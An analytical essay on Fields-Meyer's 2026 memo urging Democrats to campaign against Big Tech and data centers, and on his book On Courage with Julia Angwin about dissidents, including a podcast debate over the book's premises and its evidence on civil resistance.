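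The best support for Fields-Meyer's reading comes from AI executives and leading Republicans on the other side, who said that data centers had become a proxy for feelings about AI in general, according to Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026). The Senate Republicans' campaign committee warned AI companies in a memo that if Senator Jon Husted lost in Ohio and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country "will not go near the next one." Husted lost to Brown. Whether or not data centers caused his defeat, politicians who believe they did will act as though voters had given a mandate.

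Advocates were quick to declare a mandate. Radsch (2026), in *Voters Handed Congress a Mandate to Confront Corporate Power and Technofascism*, treated the results as a referendum on Big Tech and AI. She works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, so her conclusion is unsurprising. A year earlier, Pluribus News' *Big Tech friends, foes trumpet vastly different election takeaways* (2025) reported that the technology industry's friends and critics had drawn opposite lessons from the same state elections, with a trade group crediting Democratic wins in New Jersey and Virginia to "tech optimism."

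The Ash Center's brief on the election, *What the 2026 Midterm Results Mean for Technology Policy*, combines the local measures with the proposals of newly elected officials. This is a sensible way to look for a national platform, because officials' proposals can cover far more than one building site. But this approach can't show that people voted for those officials because of their proposals.

Local votes strengthen one part of the memo, Fields-Meyer's complaint that without federal standards, each community has to negotiate alone with some of the world's most powerful companies. Newton noted that AI companies can respond to a ban by building in another state or country. A town that keeps a data center out has no control over the electricity prices or pollution the project causes elsewhere.

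### Would bold proposals be enough?

The comparison with 2008 is too harsh on Democrats. In 2010 they passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which restricted banks' trading with their own money and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Fields-Meyer wrote that they had focused on relief for families and businesses, but many critics on the left complain that the government rescued the banks and gave homeowners too little relief. He is right that the largest banks kept most of their power. Social media may be a better example for his argument. Newton recalled that Congress passed no meaningful regulation despite years of public anger after the 2016 election, leaving the matter mostly to judges and juries.

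To avoid a repeat, Fields-Meyer wants proposals as clear as "cancel student debt," "ban non-compete agreements" and "universal healthcare." He wrote that such framing can change the national debate "and ease the path for progress." All three changed the debate, but none became national policy in the form he describes.

In June 2023, the Supreme Court struck down Biden's plan to cancel up to $20,000 per student borrower. His administration did cancel the debts of about five million people, but through older programs with complicated eligibility rules, such as the one for public servants. In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission banned most non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining a competitor. A federal judge in Texas threw out the ban before it took effect, and the commission gave up its appeal in 2025. Many Democrats have sought universal health care for generations, but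 Congress has never passed it.

Student debt and non-competes fit his theory particularly badly, because the slogans worked but the policies failed in court, where judges ruled that the government lacked the legal authority for them. Clear language could still help elect a Congress that grants such authority, which may be all he means by easing the path. But then his argument also needs a plan for passing laws and defending them, which the memo lacks. The new Democratic majorities will also face Trump's veto until January 2029.

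The memo also offers few proposals of the kind it asks for. Apart from the data center plans, Fields-Meyer refers readers to organizations with their own ideas, including the Roosevelt Institute. The institute's interview with Asad Ramzanali, *The Race to Regulate New Tech*, has a good example. Ramzanali, who was OSTP's chief of staff when Fields-Meyer worked in one of its divisions, said that if people are upset about constant surveillance, the government should ban surveillance business models instead of making companies offer an opt-out hidden in their settings. Anyone can understand that rule, although lawyers would still have to define a surveillance business model.

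Fields-Meyer listed "fight algorithmic discrimination" among ideas that are too hard to explain to the average person. It was one of the five principles of the AI Bill of Rights, which he had helped write. He seems to object to the wording rather than the goal, since the 2024 op-ed had already described similar harms in everyday language. But discrimination is missing from the memo's list of harms, which covers worker surveillance, rents and groceries, social media and cryptocurrency.

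That omission shows a risk in his strategy. High rents hurt most renters, while a biased tenant-screening score may hurt only a minority of them, so a party seeking the most popular grievance has a reason to leave the score out. Civil rights law exists partly because majorities overlook such harms. The data center campaigns offer one way to combine a popular grievance with concern for harms to minorities. Mahoney reported that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color, and that Black environmental groups in Memphis had led an early fight over pollution from Musk's xAI facility.

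### The case for data centers and lighter rules

Some Democrats think the party is making a mistake. In April 2026 the centrist group Third Way urged it to embrace data center growth while dealing with energy demand, and called a construction moratorium "understandable" but "misguided" (Acharya and Portuondo 2026, *Centrist group*). Supporters also point to the local economy. Husted backed tax breaks for data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor and described them as a tremendous opportunity for the state.

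After the election, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity, according to Hashim. If AI turns out to be as useful as its developers expect, blocking data centers would deprive ordinary people of some of the benefits. A moratorium is also poorly suited to Fields-Meyer's purposes, because rent-setting and worker-tracking programs can run in existing data centers. This supports his view that data centers shouldn't be the whole agenda, but it also raises doubts about starting with them.

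Juleanna Glover, a longtime adviser to chief executives, made a more tactical argument against taking on the industry. In 2020 she tried to get Biden's campaign to call Musk, who was starting to complain about Biden, but the campaign ignored her. In 2026 she urged Democrats to leave the other tech giants alone, according to *Can Democrats afford to take on Big Tech?* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Musk's later support for Trump makes her concern easy to understand, but his poor return on the midterms suggests that Democrats can sometimes withstand such opposition.

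Democrats were already divided over AI in January 2026. Some wanted a populist message against tech billionaires, others wanted one friendlier to innovation, and advocacy groups objected that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI were too close to the industry, according to *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

The advocacy group Climate Power proposed a narrower platform in the same month as Fields-Meyer's memo. It wanted Democrats to unite around making technology companies pay their own way, powering data centers with clean energy and giving communities a "real say," according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). The platform does not address surveillance or rents, but it is much closer than his broad program to what voters in the 41 local contests were deciding.

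## Political risk and dissent: the New Yorker essay and On Courage

Fields-Meyer wrote his August memo for politicians. *On Courage*, published two months earlier, is for people who hold no office and could lose a job, or much more, by objecting to what their government or employer is doing.

### From essay to book

Julia Angwin, his co-author, had reported on technology companies for decades and met him at an AI conference. In *A Threat Model for Opposing Authoritarianism*, Angwin (2025) recalled waking up the morning after the 2024 election thinking that her "threat model" was wrong. In computer security, a threat model is a judgment about which dangers are likely enough to plan for, since nobody can guard against all of them. She had built hers around companies that collect personal data. She had not planned for a government that would pool its databases, with a tech CEO's help, and use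 them to pursue political enemies.

Angwin asked Fields-Meyer to put her in touch with the exiled dissidents at Harvard's Ash Center. The two held their first interview on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. Fields-Meyer said in KQED's *Global Dissidents Give Lessons In Courage* (2026) that early interviewees responded with "light scorn" to the idea that Americans could learn from them. By the end of March, when the administration was detaining students for deportation and pressing law firms into agreements, interviewees were offering rapid-fire advice instead.

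The New Yorker published their essay, "So You Want to Be a Dissident?", on April 12, 2025. Several publishers then asked them to write a book quickly. In *We were already dissidents*, Angwin told Molloy that they had a deal in June and delivered the manuscript in December. They had spoken to more than 100 people on five continents and drawn 16 lessons from them. The episode page for the Ash Center's *Terms of Engagement*, the podcast on which Fields-Meyer discussed the book, describes him as "crisscrossing the globe" for two years. But the publication and delivery dates leave less than a year for the manuscript's interviews, and the first ones took place on Zoom.

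### Who counts as a dissident

Fields-Meyer told the podcast's hosts that the book is for anybody who objects to something unjust and risks something, such as a job, physical safety or their life, by speaking out or acting. The interviewees include a mother in Venezuela who left the ruling movement when she could no longer feed her children, and a 73-year-old in Virginia who escorts patients into an abortion clinic (Goodman, 2026, *Vermont Conversation*). Almost none of them liked the word "dissident." They thought of themselves as acting for something, such as fair wages or free expression, and Angwin said she and Fields-Meyer more or less apologize to them for using the word.

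Fields-Meyer describes four steps that most of these people took:

1. They weighed an immediate fear, such as losing a job, against the fear of betraying their values. The authors call this moment a "moral collision."
2. They found a "political home," a small group that shared their values and met regularly.
3. They avoided needless mistakes that would give the authorities an easy way to punish them.
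4. They widened the movement to include people who disagreed with them about other things.

Fields-Meyer and Angwin interviewed only people who had acted. Someone who felt both fears and kept quiet would not be in the book, so the interviews can't show that the second fear is what makes people speak. Fields-Meyer also said that most interviewees shared clear values rather than a stubborn temperament. But he and Angwin had deliberately tried to include fewer stubborn people, so their selection produced part of that finding.

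In *The Small Acts That Keep Democracies Alive*, Fields-Meyer and Angwin attribute silence to a survival instinct and to the belief that nobody else objects. People may also stay silent because nobody has asked them to act. The strongest predictor of whether people take political action is whether someone asks them to, according to the summary of the pair's interview with the podcaster Scott Galloway in StationLM's *The New Playbook for Resisting Authoritarianism* (2026). Nathan Law, later a leader of Hong Kong's democracy movement, started by passing out water bottles. The explanation that nobody asked is more useful to an organizer than the theory about values, because asking people for a small favor is much easier than changing what they believe.

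### The housing lawyer

The book opens with Paul Osadebe, who had enforced the Fair Housing Act at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) since 2021. An extract in The Handbasket's *How a former HUD civil rights lawyer courageously challenged Trump* describes his first weeks under the new administration. His managers barred staff from discussing civil rights complaints with outsiders. They dropped a case against a mostly white homeowners' association near Dallas that had tried to push out low-income Black residents. On February 14, 2025, they fired a fifth of the fair housing office.

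Osadebe expected to lose his income if he spoke up, and he worried that strangers would track down his parents and harass them. His sister reminded him that the family had no safety net. But he had gone to a formerly segregated law school, and he did not want to live in a country without civil rights. He cleared out his office so he would have little to carry if guards marched him out. Then he went on local television the day after the firings and on MSNBC the day after that.

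As a steward in his union, he already had a political home. That fall, he and three colleagues took an emergency complaint to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office and to the press (Flanders, 2025). According to The Real News Network, HUD fired him and another of the four, Palmer Heenan, on September 29, a week after Warren called for an inspector general to investigate. Fields-Meyer said on the podcast that Congress investigated, but the news reports describe only Warren's request.

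Osadebe and other former colleagues are suing the administration. In April 2026 he helped launch a website of anonymous letters from HUD employees, and told NPR that staff still weren't allowed to work on cases about race or gender, according to Michigan Public's *Dear America* (2026). The housing secretary, Scott Turner, disagrees. He said Biden's officials had "weaponized" the law and presumed that too many Americans were racists, and that he was restoring sanity to enforcement. He cited a proposal to end liability for disparate impact, or unintentional discrimination, among his changes.

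### Surveillance and safety

Most of the essay's safety advice concerns the third step. Angwin's summary recommends using encrypted and disappearing messages, deleting old posts, and perhaps giving up dating apps, which conservative activists have used to record opponents secretly. It also recommends that people remove their address and phone number from online databases. The government already knows where they live, but this makes it harder for online mobs to find them. The summary also suggests keeping separate phones for work and home, so that a search of one doesn't expose the other, and cleaning up any phone before taking it across a border.

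Angwin and Fields-Meyer also advise paying taxes and obeying traffic laws, because authoritarian governments often pursue critics over minor offenses. This only helps while the law permits dissent. An extract from their book (2026) describes how Hungary's government investigated the news site Atlatszo in 2024 for supposedly gathering intelligence for a foreign power. Its editor, Tamás Bodoky, sued for defamation and won. The next year the government proposed a law that could bar such outlets from taking foreign donations, however carefully they kept their accounts.

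By the time the book was finished, Angwin had come to believe that the real protection is other people. She had hoped for codebooks and spycraft, and told Molloy that reaching this conclusion "hurt my soul." One chapter is about a woman whose neighbors warned her of a stalker outside. Angwin realized that she didn't know her own neighbors, so she put flyers on every house on the block and held a party.

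This protection has limits too. A neighbor's video showed the world immigration agents taking a Tufts University student off the street, but it did not stop them. The authors also advise sharing sensitive information only with people one really trusts, which is harder in a movement that welcomes strangers. Such a movement could presumably keep its plans within a small group and its protests open to everyone, but newcomers would then have less say.

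### Does resistance work?

In the essay, Angwin and Fields-Meyer based their case for the fourth step partly on the work of the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied more than 600 mass movements since 1900 and found that most regimes can't withstand active opposition from 3.5% of the population. In the United States that would be about 12 million people.

Archon Fung, the Ash Center's director and one of the podcast's hosts, said a second statistic motivates the book, but the transcript garbles it as "751," then as 7% and 1%. Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling produced the original numbers, which Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* reports correctly. When people rely only on elections, lawsuits and legislation, the chance of stopping democratic backsliding, the gradual dismantling of a democracy by its elected leaders, is about 7.5%.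 With a civil resistance movement that also uses protests, boycotts and strikes, it is 51.7%. Fung described the figures as shares of the countries that had recovered, but they are success rates for two groups of countries.

The gap is enormous, but the movements may not have caused all of it. In *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, Pinckney and Trilling (2025) wrote that civil resistance "is associated with" protecting democracy. A movement may grow large because the leader is already unpopular, and an unpopular leader is also easier to vote out. Elections can also reverse backsliding, as they did in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023, where broad movements supported the opposition. Pinckney and Trilling also found that resistance succeeds less often against backsliding than against outright autocracies, so Chenoweth's threshold may be too optimistic for the United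 States.

Fields-Meyer and Angwin write that unlikely coalitions have formed around a shared enemy rather than specific policies. That fits poorly with the broad program against Big Tech in Fields-Meyer's August memo, because a coalition wide enough to defeat a president may well include people who would never vote for that program.

### The challenges from Fung and Richer

Fung's co-host, Stephen Richer, used to run voter registration in Maricopa County, Arizona. Both men know Fields-Meyer from Harvard and like the book, but they pressed him on its premises.

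They first discussed whether the United States is in an authoritarian moment. On the show's scale, where one is normal democratic politics and five is the verge of collapse, Fields-Meyer chose three and a half to four. Richer put a previous guest, the former House speaker Kevin McCarthy, at about one. Fields-Meyer cited scholars such as Steven Levitsky, Trump's statement that only his own morality limits his power, and the V-Dem Institute, which rates the world's democracies and no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy. Three months later the opposition won both houses of Congress, which is evidence against the most pessimistic assessments but doesn't settle the question. In the system Levitsky calls competitive authoritarianism, elections still take place, usually without massive fraud, but the government uses the state to tilt them.

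Richer then asked about the California farm workers in the book, who were up against private growers. He thought the book's dissidents were defined by what they stood to lose, whoever their opponent was. By that test, he said, a Democratic politician who attacks Trump is hardly a dissident, since it's good politics. Fields-Meyer agreed that a labor dispute isn't state repression, but said that this is "not a book for the literalist" and that strikes and boycotts work against governments as well. This is a good reason to study farm workers, but it leaves the definition of a dissident very wide. A civil servant who lost his job for resisting one of Biden's policies would qualify if he sincerely thought it unjust, and the research on backsliding doesn't cover most disputes with an employer.

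Richer asked whether these people had succeeded, given that many are dead or in exile, or have lost in some other way. Fung distinguished two kinds of success, staying true to one's values and making society more democratic. Fields-Meyer replied that the second is impossible without the first, and admitted that the book doesn't resolve the contradiction. He called the book a "buffet menu" of ways to join in and left the theory of how to win to scholars.

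His examples were stronger. A Brown University professor who isn't a US citizen testified against the policy of deporting people for their political views, though the Justice Department wouldn't promise to leave her alone, and her side won in court. A weaker example was his claim that Rutgers professors had "basically created a NATO for universities." Faculty senates did endorse a mutual defense pact, but Angwin told Galloway that no university president had ever committed to it. She still thinks the pressure from below strengthened the presidents' resolve, which is plausible but hard to check.

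Fung also observed that courage seems rarer among chief executives, university presidents and law firm partners. Fields-Meyer said that such people rise by avoiding risk, and that some risk-taking can be taught. The second claim is the reason for the book, but interviews can't test it when most of the people interviewed had no such training.

These exchanges are tougher than anything in the published reviews. The Kirkus review of *On Courage* is a single paragraph that mostly summarizes the book and calls its advice useful. No critical review is known. The book became a New York Times bestseller, helped by a summer of interviews with largely sympathetic hosts. Galloway was blunter than most, saying that talking to the authors from the safety of Harvard didn't strike him as courage. That seems unfair to people who took their risks before they went into exile.

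### Staying in government during the Gaza war

A listener asked the podcast whether someone inside an organization that is doing wrong should leave or try to change it. Fields-Meyer had faced this choice. He was in the White House when the Gaza war began in October 2023, and came to see what was happening to the Palestinians as "an extraordinary injustice and worse." He stayed until the following spring. He and colleagues whose jobs, like his, had no direct connection to the war tried to push their bosses toward a different policy.

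He argued that being so close to power was a privilege and that not using it would have been an abdication. The outcomes they wanted didn't happen, he said, "but at least we tried." He had a line past which he would have quit, but didn't say what it was. Richer, who disagrees with him about the war, pointed out that quitting is itself a privilege for people without a family to feed.

No public record shows what Fields-Meyer did inside the administration, so his own account is the only evidence. That account is believable because other staff were doing similar things. *Not a Day Goes by Where I Don't Think About Leaving* (Kane, 2024) reports that some State Department employees signed internal memos of dissent within two weeks of Israel's assault, and that administration staffers held a ceasefire vigil outside the White House that December.

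Lily Greenberg Call, by contrast, resigned on May 15, 2024. She was a political appointee at the Interior Department, so her job was also far from the war. She said the administration's leaders were not listening to their colleagues or to the majority of Americans who wanted a ceasefire, according to Democracy Now!'s *Breaking Ranks with Biden on Gaza*. If she was right, there was little point in staying to persuade them, and an official who stays also lends the government her name.

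Fung brought up the judges in apartheid South Africa who debated whether to resign. A judge who stayed could give a protester a lighter sentence than his replacement would. Fields-Meyer thought this kind of harm reduction is often defensible. It fits his own case poorly, though, because a technology adviser had no such decisions to make about Gaza. His better argument was that a resignation gets attention only briefly, but that is less true when many people resign. DAWN's *Voices of Conscience* describes an event in July 2024 where nine former officials who had resigned over the war appeared together. They were still making their case in public two months after Greenberg Call had left.
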